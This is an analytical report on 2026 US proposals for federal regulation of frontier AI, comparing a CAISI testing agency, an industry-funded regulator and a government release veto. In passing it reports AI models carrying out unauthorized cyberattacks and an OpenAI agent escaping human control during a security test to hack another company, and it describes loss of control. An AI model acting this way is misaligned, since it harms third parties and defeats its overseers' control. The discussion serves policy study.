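# Federal regulation of frontier AI in the United States: a government agency, an industry-funded regulator, or a government veto on releases

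## Where federal rules for frontier AI stand

As of December 2026, the United States has no federal statute on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, though several states have their own laws. Federal officials examine these systems before release only if the developer agrees. During 2026, developers, members of Congress and the White House all proposed federal legislation. Three of the proposals came from leading developers in June. OpenAI proposed a stronger federal agency that tests models, Google proposed a regulator funded by the industry and supervised by the government, and Anthropic proposed giving the government power to stop dangerous releases.

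### Frontier models and the harms at issue

Which models count as frontier models changes from year to year, but a statute has to define them clearly enough for a company to know whether the law binds it. Drafters usually set a threshold for the amount of computation used in training, counted in FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation), and sometimes add a test of the company's revenue or the model's capabilities. Each proposal draws the line differently, and some do not draw it yet. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out that OpenAI set no threshold in its plan. A startup therefore cannot tell when the audit and testing requirements would begin to apply to it. Khan puts the number of frontier developers, the companies that train frontier models, at roughly five.

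The plans aim to prevent a few very severe harms. One is that a model could help an attacker develop weapons, especially biological ones, by supplying expertise the attacker lacks. Another is cyberattack, in which a model finds and exploits weaknesses in other people's computer systems, on a user's orders or on its own. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes frontier models that have already carried out attacks nobody had authorized. A broader harm is loss of control, in which a system acts against its developer's intentions and people cannot correct it or shut it down.

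Automated AI research, or recursive self-improvement, is the use of AI systems to develop more capable AI systems. It is on the list because of the worry that models would improve faster than anyone could check them, and that people would understand less and less about how new models were developed. This reason differs from the others because faster research does not in itself hurt anyone.

OpenAI's list of harms is similar to this one but adds chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Khan finds no agreed way to evaluate a model for any of these harms, and no accepted measurement at all for loss of control or recursive self-improvement. This is a problem for every plan, because a regulator cannot enforce a limit it has no way to measure.

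The list omits privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs, though most existing AI regulation deals with harms of that sort. Khan calls the narrow scope defensible, because catastrophic harms fall within it, and also convenient for the companies. The scope also matters for preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. If Congress preempts state rules on "frontier safety", somebody will have to decide which rules that covers.

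### CAISI, self-regulatory organizations and the release veto

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests AI models by agreement with their developers. A developer can decline without breaking federal law. Such testing, done by someone other than the developer before the public can use the model, is called pre-release evaluation. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes making CAISI the government's primary institution for frontier safety. The White House's executive order of June 2 instead put the National Security Agency in charge of evaluating the risks, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026).

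A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private, industry-funded body that writes and enforces binding rules for its members. Unlike a trade association, it answers to a government agency that approves its rules, hears appeals from its decisions and can act in its place. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates securities brokers under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for the power grid under the oversight of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. Google calls an SRO for AI a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO.

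The standard worry about an SRO is regulatory capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates rather than the public. Government agencies can also be captured, and Khan raises this concern about CAISI, which under OpenAI's plan would develop its measurement methods with the companies it measures.

A release veto is the legal power to forbid, delay or suspend the release of a model. Anthropic's plan is based on aviation regulation. As Khan describes it, the government could block a model that fails its tests, or reverse a release that has already happened. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would instead create an emergency power. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order could also cover internal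 deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside the company before or without any public release.

Timing matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters the developer publishes so that anyone can run or alter them. Nobody can recall the copies once they are published, so an order to suspend the model would come too late, and only a veto before release would do much good.

### Four questions for every plan

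Anyone who drafts a federal regime has to decide who writes the rules, who tests the models, who can stop a release, and who pays.

Congress can write the rules into the statute, where they are hard to change, or leave them to an agency, which under the Administrative Procedure Act must normally publish a draft, take comments and give reasons. An SRO can draft the rules for its supervising agency to approve. Or each developer can write its own safety framework, with the law requiring only that the developer follow it. These approaches are often combined. Under OpenAI's plan, federal law would set the general duties, but the yearly audit, as Khan reads the plan, would check a company against its own framework.

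The testers may be government staff, private auditors, employees of an SRO or the developer itself. OpenAI would have CAISI evaluate models before release and private firms audit the companies each year. Khan doubts that the private audits are needed, since with so few developers, government assessors could be quicker and more independent than an auditing industry that does not yet exist.

Taxpayers can fund the work through appropriations, which Congress may cut in any year, or developers can pay for it through fees. Fees do not require an SRO, since the Food and Drug Administration, a government agency, collects them from drug makers. OpenAI did not say who would pay the costs of compliance. This matters because its plan would let a developer release a model once a deadline had passed, even if CAISI had not finished testing. How much CAISI could test by then would depend on its staff and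 equipment, so a small budget would weaken the check even if no one voted to weaken it.

Congress can decide whether a regulator may block a release separately from whether that regulator is a government agency or an industry-funded body. OpenAI's plan includes a government agency and a compulsory test but gives the agency no power to block a release. Anthropic's plan also relies on the government and does give it that power. FINRA can already bar a broker from the securities business, and Congress could similarly let an industry-funded self-regulatory organization (SRO) for AI refuse a release, with an appeal to the supervising agency. Congress could also limit the SRO to testing and publishing its findings.

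Arguments for one institution over another are mostly about expertise, independence and speed, which affect how well an institution would use a veto. Whether any institution should have a veto depends on other things, such as how reliable the tests are and how much harm would come from wrongly delaying or permitting a release.

### The law in December 2026 and the incoming Congress

For now, the binding rules are state rules. California's SB 53 is in force, and New York and Illinois have similar measures. The federal measures are voluntary and consist of the review under the June order and an accord that the heads of the largest AI companies signed with President Trump in September.

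Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. They have won 260 of the 435 House seats, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*, which includes the result of a December 3 recount in Minnesota. Slightly older reports give 258 or 259. Republicans have won at least 173, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026), and are favored in the December 12 Louisiana runoffs for the last two seats. Democrats will have a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate. The new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, and Trump's term runs until January 2029.

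These majorities are large, but the Democrats still cannot legislate alone. Most bills need 60 votes to advance in the Senate (The Korea Times, *Schumer defeats leftist challenge to lead US Senate Democrats*, 2026), and the Democrats are four short. Chuck Schumer, their leader, says his caucus will discuss whether to reform or abolish that rule. Even if the rule were abolished, the president could still veto bills, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If every member voted and every Democrat was in favor, an override would need the votes of 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

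A federal statute before 2029 therefore very probably needs Trump's signature. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that he has repeatedly said little regulation is needed. He sounded more accommodating toward Democrats in general on December 1, when WPXI's *The Latest* quoted him as saying "we want to make deals too", though the subject it singles out is healthcare. Some Republicans in Congress are interested in regulation. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, told reporters that he hopes for common ground on catastrophic risk. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed in September for a vote on their AI bill.

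Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggests that Democrats align their bills with the legislative framework that the White House issued in March. AP says the framework covers child protection, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education. None of these topics concerns harms specific to frontier AI, so aligning with the framework might win the president's signature without by itself producing any rule on testing or release.

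The incoming leaders have promised fairly little. Hakeem Jeffries, whom House Democrats have nominated for speaker, said in September that Congress should "act urgently" and slow the pace of development, but ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026) mentions no bill that he backed. That month, 107 House Democrats asked the Republican speaker to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards (Stan, *Action, not vacation*, 2026). Since the election, Jeffries' priorities have been healthcare costs, immigration and the war with Iran, according to Figueroa and Miranda in *Jeffries Chosen To Lead US House Dems*. The AI rules he would push for are yet to be determined, according to Truthout's *Jeffries Staffer Created AI Program to Monitor Communications of Democratic Caucus Members*.

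Schumer has gone a little further. His spokeswoman promised "comprehensive legislation" on risks to national security, workers and consumers, with an agenda ready in January, but did not say what it would contain. Chris Van Hollen, who challenged him and lost by 38 votes to 12, had been more specific. Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator from Colorado, wrote to both men on November 19 to ask for a "day-one plan" that included outside evaluation of models. Van Hollen replied by pledging to pursue basic AI safety legislation within 100 days. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid*, the pledge included compulsory independent evaluations and clearer liability for risks from models that a company uses only internally. It does not bind Schumer. In these public statements, neither Schumer nor Jeffries has committed to a testing agency, an SRO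 or a release veto.

They have not settled the procedure either. Hickenlooper wants a select committee on AI. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Schumer has not said where he stands on a special committee and that Jeffries had not ruled one out as of October, while some incoming House chairs are lobbying against the idea to protect their jurisdictions. AP reported on December 4 that there was no consensus on the core of a bill or on whether it should preempt state law. The FRONTIER Act began with a Republican and a Democratic author, but Lau and colleagues cite a report that Lori Trahan is rewriting it and may proceed without the Republican, Jay Obernolte, who has not accepted the changes. Losing him would hurt the bill's chances, because it needs Republican votes or a Republican signature to become law.

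Voters cared about AI, though it is hard to say what they want done. In one exit poll, 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined the two, so someone angry about an electricity bill would give the same answer as someone afraid of a rogue model. In a more relevant AP-NORC poll from September, 64% thought AI was developing too fast.

Congress can investigate without the president's signature. The new majorities will be able to subpoena companies and officials from January, and *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects many promises to do so. Hearings on AI companies look much more likely in 2027 than a statute.

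### The main proposals of 2026

The months given for the FRONTIER Act, the Warner framework and the superintelligence bill come from Crowell & Moring. Other accounts may date the FRONTIER Act's introduction slightly later.

- March: the White House's legislative framework on AI
- June 2: OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*
- Early June: the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan
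- June 10: Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, with an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei
- June: Google's proposal for a FARO
- June: the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan
- July: Senator Mark Warner's Framework for America's AI Future
- September: the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar
- October: Senator Maria Cantwell's framework for AI governance

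## A federal agency that tests models but cannot block them

OpenAI's blueprint of June 2, 2026 would give the federal government a permanent office for testing frontier models. Developers would have to submit their most capable models to it, but they would still decide whether to release them. The blueprint builds on the state laws in California, New York and Illinois, adds a formal role for CAISI, and would then have Congress preempt state rules on the same risks.

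### Building up CAISI first

OpenAI's plan comes in stages so that CAISI has staff and equipment before it takes on new duties. Congress would first make the office permanent by statute and fund it. Its director would report directly to the Secretary of Commerce or another senior Cabinet-level official. OpenAI cites the special hiring powers of CHIPS for America, the Commerce Department's semiconductor subsidy program, as a way for CAISI to recruit quickly and offer competitive pay. Industry researchers could also serve temporary tours in government.

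Other agencies would lend staff and share data on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. CAISI would also get access to classified computers, either its own or another agency's, powerful enough to evaluate a frontier model. This access to secret data and computers is probably the best reason to have a government office do the testing, because a private evaluator can ask a model about pathogens but usually cannot check the answers against classified information.

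Mandatory testing would start only "once CAISI has sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity". OpenAI does not say who would decide when CAISI is ready, and it sets no deadline. Congress could therefore delay testing indefinitely by underfunding CAISI, without repealing the statute. Drafters could fix this fairly easily, for example with a start date that could be changed only if the Secretary published a finding.

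### From submission to release

Once the duty applied, a release would go roughly as follows.

1. The developer submits a model above the statutory threshold to CAISI before releasing it to the public. Later versions go back for testing only if they cross a further threshold, so routine updates would not each need a new evaluation.
2. CAISI tests what the model can do and how well its safeguards work, and assesses the risk of the system as the public would use it.
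3. CAISI recommends mitigations. It does not approve or block the release.
4. The developer decides whether to release the model, and publishes the findings and its response to them.
5. If CAISI has not finished by the statutory deadline, the developer may release the model without penalty.

OpenAI leaves the length of the deadline to Congress. OpenAI's proposal would excuse the developer from waiting whenever the delay came from "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints" at CAISI, and "other" could cover many kinds of delay. OpenAI does not say whether the deadline would be extended if a developer gave CAISI only limited access to the model for the first two weeks.

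The timing of publication is also undecided. If the developer may wait until the day of release to publish, nobody outside the company and the government can react to a bad finding in time to affect the release. A finding that a model helps with making a biological weapon would need heavy redaction to be published responsibly, so the public might learn the least about the most dangerous results.

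A separate part of the plan gives developers some reason to wait for CAISI even after the deadline. Federal agencies would not allow a frontier system on government-owned systems and devices until it had gone through a recognized safety evaluation, and would not buy products that rely on an unevaluated system for sensitive work. A developer that released an untested model could lose government customers until the evaluation was done. The ban would be less useful against a model that CAISI has tested and found dangerous, because OpenAI would require an evaluation without specifying what result the model needs.

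### Audits and periodic assessments

A test before release covers one model at one moment, so OpenAI also proposes two kinds of outside review. One is a yearly private audit of large developers, which would cover their internal controls, their governance, and their compliance with the law and their own safety frameworks.

In the other, more technical review, organizations certified by CAISI would periodically assess developers above certain capability thresholds. OpenAI wants these assessors to focus first on progress toward recursive self-improvement, along with internal deployment, the security of model weights and the quality of each developer's monitoring. They would use measurements shared by developers and methods developed by CAISI, and report their findings to CAISI. OpenAI does not specify how often the assessments would take place.

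Few organizations can do this work now, and OpenAI would let CAISI award grants to create more of them. Khan's doubt about building an industry to audit about five companies applies here too. One advantage over the release test is that no product launch has to wait for these assessments, so an assessor who needs another month can take it.

### Why OpenAI would withhold a veto

The first argument for an agency without a veto is that evaluators cannot yet measure much. Khan found that they have no agreed method for any of the harms on OpenAI's list. An agency that had to approve each model would have to turn uncertain results into a yes or a no, and it would make mistakes in both directions. Wrongly refusing a model would keep a useful one from the public, but wrongly approving one could be worse, because the developer could cite the approval as proof that the government had found the model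 safe. Officials who only report results can write that the evidence is mixed without having to decide whether to allow the release.

A veto also means that any shortage of resources at the agency delays the companies. If three developers submitted models in the same month and CAISI had staff to test only one, two would have to wait. Under OpenAI's rule, those two could release their models untested. That keeps a new office from holding up releases, and perhaps from making powerful enemies before it has learned its job, but it is also where the plan gives up the most safety. The agency can also issue recommendations faster than orders, because a company that receives an order can usually demand reasons and go to court.

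OpenAI argues more broadly that representative government, rather than companies acting alone, must set the rules for frontier AI and have a say in how fast it develops. Congress would define the legal duties, CAISI would supply the findings, and Congress could tighten the law if those findings became more worrying.

This is somewhat inconsistent with leaving every release decision to the developer. If elected officials should influence the pace of development, it is not obvious why they should have no say over a model that the government's own testers consider dangerous. One possible answer is that the office has to exist before anyone can sensibly trust it with more power. OpenAI wants CAISI to be able to take on new responsibilities as risks become clearer, and a later Congress could add a veto.

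In the meantime, the plan depends on disclosure. A federal finding would be harder to dismiss than a critic's, and the developer would have to answer it publicly. Business customers, insurers and investors would read the exchange, as would members of Congress deciding whether to change the law. That may well be enough for many findings, because a company that can fix a weak safeguard in a week has little reason to defend it publicly.

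### Releasing a model after a bad finding

Suppose CAISI finds that users can get around a new model's refusals and obtain real help with making a pathogen, and it recommends a stronger filter. If the developer thinks the finding is exaggerated, the evaluation rule still allows it to release the model that afternoon, once it has published the finding with a few pages on why the remaining risk is acceptable.

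OpenAI would also oblige companies to "implement appropriate safeguards" and to explain why any remaining risks are appropriately managed, with enforceable consequences for companies that fail in their safety obligations. It does not say who would decide what is appropriate, and much of the plan's strength depends on that. If a court or an agency decides, releasing a model against CAISI's advice could bring a fine or even an injunction. If the developer decides, the duty adds little to the duty to publish.

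The reply is that the developer would still be accountable for any harm that followed. OpenAI wants liability law to preserve accountability for severe harms, without "blanket safe harbors". In an ordinary negligence case, the plaintiff must show that the harm was foreseeable and that a reasonable company would have taken some precaution against it. A government report that identified the danger and recommended a precaution would be strong evidence on both points. The developer's lawyers would know this before the release, and many would advise following the recommendation.

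This is a real deterrent, but it works badly for the harms the plan is about. Victims can collect damages only after the harm, and only if they can trace it to the model. In the worst cases, damages could exceed everything the company owns, and beyond that point additional risk costs its owners nothing. Customers also have limited reason to punish the company, because someone who uses a model to write software loses nothing when the same model helps a stranger build a weapon. Disclosure works well when the people reading it also bear the risk, as diners do when they read a restaurant's hygiene grade, but most of the people at risk from a pathogen would not be the developer's customers.

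The deadline rule weakens this further. A plaintiff can use a bad finding as evidence against the developer, but an unfinished evaluation is much less useful. A developer that expected a bad result would therefore be better off if CAISI ran out of time. Congress could remove most of the incentive to delay by pausing the deadline whenever a developer withholds access, and by requiring CAISI to finish the evaluation and publish it after the release. It should also specify that "without penalty" rules out regulatory fines but not lawsuits.

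With those fixes, the design looks reasonable for faults that appear gradually and can be corrected by an update. It looks much weaker for open-weight models, because later corrections can't reach copies people have already downloaded, and for any harm that a single misuse could cause.

### OpenAI's call for licensing in 2023

OpenAI once asked for a stronger agency. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke the license of a company that did not meet its safety standards. Such an agency could effectively veto releases by refusing or revoking a license.

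The 2026 blueprint keeps the agency, standards and independent audits proposed in that testimony but drops the license. OpenAI justifies this by saying that good evaluation needs several sources of expertise "rather than a single institutional gatekeeper". That argument supports having several testers more than it supports having no veto, because one official could hear from all of them and then decide whether to block a release.

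Motives do not determine which design is better. Commercial interest could explain the change, since a company with more products to release has more to lose from a refusal, but critics also suspected self-interest in 2023, when they argued that licenses would protect OpenAI from smaller competitors.

On September 9, 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. In July, the company had disclosed that one of its AI agents had escaped human control during a security test and hacked another company. The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'* attributes a sudden rise in support for federal intervention to this incident. OpenAI's push is compatible with its June blueprint, which already included compulsory tests and audits. Rules can be mandatory without giving anyone the power to block a release, so the push does not by itself mean a return to licensing.

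### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, two days after OpenAI published its plan, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a broadly similar draft bill. They wanted comments before formally introducing it, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) begins with rules on frontier models and covers subjects ranging from workforce training to data center cooling.

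The draft would put CAISI into statute, under a director appointed by the Secretary of Commerce. Much of this language comes from an older bipartisan bill, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Congress would authorize $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, though it would still have to appropriate the money. The Secretary could pay technical experts as much as the vice president earns. CAISI could also charge fees to large developers and to the auditors it licenses, and spend them without waiting for an appropriation. The draft therefore gives CAISI more protection from a budget cut than OpenAI's blueprint, which relies on Congress for the office's funding.

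In other respects the draft does less than OpenAI asks. CAISI would evaluate models, but the frontier provisions would not require developers to submit them or to wait for the results before release. CAISI would also be temporary, because the section creating it expires three years after enactment, as do the transparency and audit rules. The first audits would be due within a year and further ones every six months, so a large developer might undergo four or five before the rules expired.

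The draft would have auditors judge more than OpenAI's plan would. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire an "independent verification organization", a private auditor licensed by CAISI. The auditor would check compliance, as in OpenAI's plan, but would also judge whether the developer's framework was good enough, so a company could not pass by faithfully following a weak one.

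The developer must reduce a model's catastrophic risk until the expected benefits outweigh it, considering the probability and size of both. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, through means such as weapons assistance, autonomous cyberattack or loss of control. A model with enormous expected benefits could meet this standard while carrying a serious risk. It is also unclear how an auditor would quantify the risks or the benefits, given the state of the tests.

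The auditor reports to CAISI and recommends corrections. Within 30 days of the audit, the developer must report what it has done or plans to do about them, and include the auditor's signed opinion on whether that is adequate. If new information overturns a favorable assessment, the auditor has seven days to file a supplemental report. CAISI can order an extra audit after a serious incident or a major change to a model.

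A developer could still proceed after a bad assessment. The audit section sets fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an auditor, denying it access, not filing the required report, not keeping records, or misrepresenting the results. It sets no fine for ignoring a recommended correction. However, CAISI could issue regulations that make some corrections compulsory. The draft also requires large developers to comply with their own published frameworks, so a company that had promised not to release a model above some level of risk could face a fine and an injunction if it did so. How much this requirement constrains a company depends on what it has promised.

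The public would see less than under OpenAI's plan. Developers would publish their own risk assessments when they released a model, but the auditors' reports would be exempt from freedom of information requests, and CAISI would publish only aggregate findings. The draft also bars CAISI from disclosing information that developers give it in the course of its duties unless they consent, and bars any government from using that information to regulate the activity concerned. Those duties include receiving audits and referring violations to the Attorney General. Read literally, these restrictions may conflict with the duty to refer violations, and a developer's lawyers would surely try to use them to challenge a referral.

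The draft's position on liability is close to OpenAI's. It leaves state common-law remedies intact, so people harmed by a model could still sue its developer. But it gives auditors immunity except for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. This might persuade firms to take on risky work, though a merely careless auditor would have little to fear except losing its license.

Industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed the draft, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes a House Democratic commission on AI that found the draft inadequate. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reports that many observers thought it would not get out of committee.

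Its sponsors then introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is dated July 22, which suggests that they introduced it in July rather than June. The bill gives an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security the role that the June draft gave to CAISI, and it drops the three-year limit. Only the very largest developers would now have their frameworks judged for adequacy, and they would have to publish the assessments, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving them. This moves the bill closer to OpenAI's reliance on disclosure.

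The FRONTIER Act also differs sharply from OpenAI's position. An assessor that decides a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then use the bill's emergency power to suspend the model. This closes the gap in the pathogen example, at least where the danger is imminent. But the bill does not require a government test before release, so the Secretary would often depend on a private assessor or the developer to learn of the danger.

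### Warner's Senate bills

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chairman of the Intelligence Committee, proposed a bill in July 2026 that starts with testing models before release. His Secure A.I. Development Act would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology within 90 days of enactment. The bill text (U.S. Senate, 2026) defines a frontier model as one that performs, or that someone could modify to perform, at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. It sets no computing threshold. This definition follows the danger more closely than a count of FLOP does, but a developer may not know whether the law covers its model until somebody has tested it.

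PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* would require developers to register their frontier models and give the National Security Agency the weights, and details of how to run them, at least 21 days before putting a model on the market. A company that failed to comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available. Over a year, the minimum penalty would be $36.5 million, which a large developer could afford, but the actual penalty could be higher.

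Warner's proposal goes beyond OpenAI's in two ways. First, OpenAI would have the security agencies support evaluations in coordination with CAISI, whereas Warner would give one of them the model itself. Government testers with the weights would not depend on the developer's cooperation and could work on classified systems, but the government would have to protect its copies of some of the industry's most valuable files from theft. Second, OpenAI's deadline limits how long a developer must wait for CAISI, whereas Warner's 21 days are a minimum wait. Neither proposal makes release depend on the test result.

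By September, Warner was arguing that Congress should pass a set of safety protocols before the end of the year and leave broader legislation until later. A bipartisan bill was already in preparation, and its backers included Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, but Warner declined to endorse it as a first step. He told Reuters, in an interview that The Straits Times published, that much of the bill dealt with reporting incidents after they had happened, and that "we can't wait to have an incident".

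His own September bill provided for an AI Safety Board and 45 days of access to models, more than twice the period in the July bill. OpenAI had left the length of that period to Congress. How much the testers could learn in 45 days would depend on how quickly they got full access and how many models arrived at once. A separate board would have to recruit from the same small pool of experts as CAISI, unless Congress merged the two.

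A Republican objection blocked the bill in the Senate in September, and Warner promised to keep pressing for it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). A single objection is enough to stop a bill when a senator asks to pass it by unanimous consent, so such an objection is weak evidence of how the full Senate would have voted.

Negotiations between the parties also faltered. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a joint bill the following week. The draft then under discussion would have let the government block unsafe models and so gone well beyond OpenAI's regulatory model (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By September 29 the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce anything before the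 election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

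## An industry-funded regulator under federal supervision

Google's plan would have an industry-funded self-regulatory organization (SRO) do much of the work that OpenAI assigns to CAISI. Congress has already used SROs to regulate brokers, futures trading, the power grid and horse racing. The idea of an SRO for AI went from a law student's article to a plan that the White House chief of staff was working on in less than three months.

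### From Lawfare to the White House

On April 29, 2026, Mark Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, proposed an SRO for AI in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026), published on the legal website Lawfare. He argued that a company that tests for longer releases its models later, loses customers and may lose the investors who pay for its next model. Anthropic had recently dropped a safety guarantee because its competitors were "blazing ahead". If every frontier developer had to join one body and obey its rules, the careful company would no longer be at a disadvantage. Thomas wanted to build on the Frontier Model Forum, a voluntary industry group to which every major developer except xAI belonged.

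Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) adopted the structure in June, linking to Thomas's article, and named it a FARO. On July 14 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, published a personal version of the idea, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which called for a "Standards Body" modelled on FINRA. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft were among those who praised it, according to Peers in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*.

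Three days later Eastland and Cook of Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan inside the administration. The new regulator would report to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, and President Trump had not yet seen it. The plan was partly meant to replace improvised interventions. In the preceding weeks the government had imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models and had asked OpenAI to change a model before releasing it, and both companies called this excessive. Wall Street firms, which feared cyberattacks, would also help set the standards. Eastland and Cook found it unclear what tests the regulator would run, who would pay for it, and what the SEC would do.

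The administration drafted an executive order, which circulated internally and then stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Wall Street Journal reporting from September, which appears in Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, explains why. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk each told Trump that they preferred the existing light-touch approach. They worried about who would sit on the new body and that it would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Trump did not agree to set it up. Musk had praised Hassabis's proposal in July, but that did not lead him to support an actual regulator.

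The accord that Trump and the company heads signed later in September relies largely on voluntary measures, such as internal and external auditors, and AP reports that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". No agency supervises the accord, so it is not an SRO. The SRO idea may still come back. In October Trump reportedly chose Jay Clayton, who chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, to lead a task force with 120 days to recommend what the government should do about AI (The Indian Express' *Who is Jay Clayton*). Its report would be due around early February 2027. Clayton knows the FINRA model well from the SEC, but he may not recommend copying it.

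An executive order could have created only part of a self-regulatory organization. In Thomas's view, Congress must legislate to compel companies to join, make the rules binding and exempt members from antitrust law when they coordinate on safety. Without Congress, the president could sponsor a voluntary body under the Defense Production Act and favor compliant developers in federal purchasing, but developers could still decline to join.

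### Google's FARO

Under Google's plan, a company would become a member once it had developed a frontier model, defined at first by a training threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Google considers any such threshold a crude measure of risk, and wants the FARO or the National Institute of Standards and Technology to replace it promptly with a test of what a model can do. The new test would cover whether a model could meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google leaves out loss of control and automated AI research, which are both on OpenAI's list, so a FARO that followed Google's plan might never test for them.

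The board would include both independent directors and industry representatives, but Google does not specify the proportion. The FARO could pay market salaries. Its staff could also hold security clearances, which would give them some of the access to classified information that is an advantage for government testers.

At first the FARO would mostly check procedures. Each developer would publish a safety framework that set risk thresholds, the safeguards required at each threshold, protection for unreleased model weights, and a plan for serious incidents. An independent auditor hired by the developer would check once a year whether the developer had followed its framework. Before releasing a materially new frontier model, the developer would attest to the FARO that it had followed the framework and applied appropriate standards for testing and reducing risk. Separately, the developer would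 give the government early access to models that advance the state of the art in sensitive areas, as the June executive order provides.

These "procedural" audits have the same weakness as the yearly audits in OpenAI's plan, because a company can pass by making modest promises and keeping them. Google proposes to address this by later moving to "substantive" audits, in which independent auditors would judge the models against benchmarks the FARO had adopted, but it gives no date for the change. Until then, the regulator would have a signed statement about each new model but no test results of its own.

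Google also wants three protections for the companies. Auditors would work from a standard, limited set of documents, such as model cards, in which a developer describes a model and its tests. The company could respond to findings and propose corrections before the auditor finalized the report. The final report would go to the FARO in confidence.

Suppose an auditor discovers that a developer skipped a biological-weapons test that its framework required. The developer could run the test and change its release checklist before the report became final. This would be good for safety and probably faster than a formal dispute. But Google does not say whether the final report would still record the failure. If it didn't, the FARO could not identify a company that made the same mistake every year. Limiting auditors to documents is more worrying, because an auditor who reads only what the developer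 chose to write down may never learn that the test was missing.

Confidentiality is better justified, because a detailed finding about a weak safeguard can help an attacker. But confidentiality also removes the public pressure that OpenAI's plan depends on. A FARO would have to replace that pressure with enforcement, and Google says very little about how that would work. It says the supervising agency would hold an "ultimate veto" over the FARO, but not what would happen to a model whose developer refused to attest, attested falsely, or later failed a substantive audit.

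### Hassabis's two phases

Hassabis is much clearer about what would happen if a model failed the tests. In the first phase, a developer could voluntarily submit a model to the Standards Body up to 30 days before launch, so one that submitted its model two days before would still be cooperating. In the second phase, once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

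Requiring models to pass a test before release would give the Standards Body a veto, subject to whatever power Congress gave the supervising agency to reverse its decisions. Hassabis's proposal is therefore closer to Anthropic's than to OpenAI's on who can stop a release, even though his institution is private and Anthropic's is governmental. If testing ran late, OpenAI would let the developer go ahead, whereas Hassabis's proposal would presumably keep the model off the market until testing was finished.

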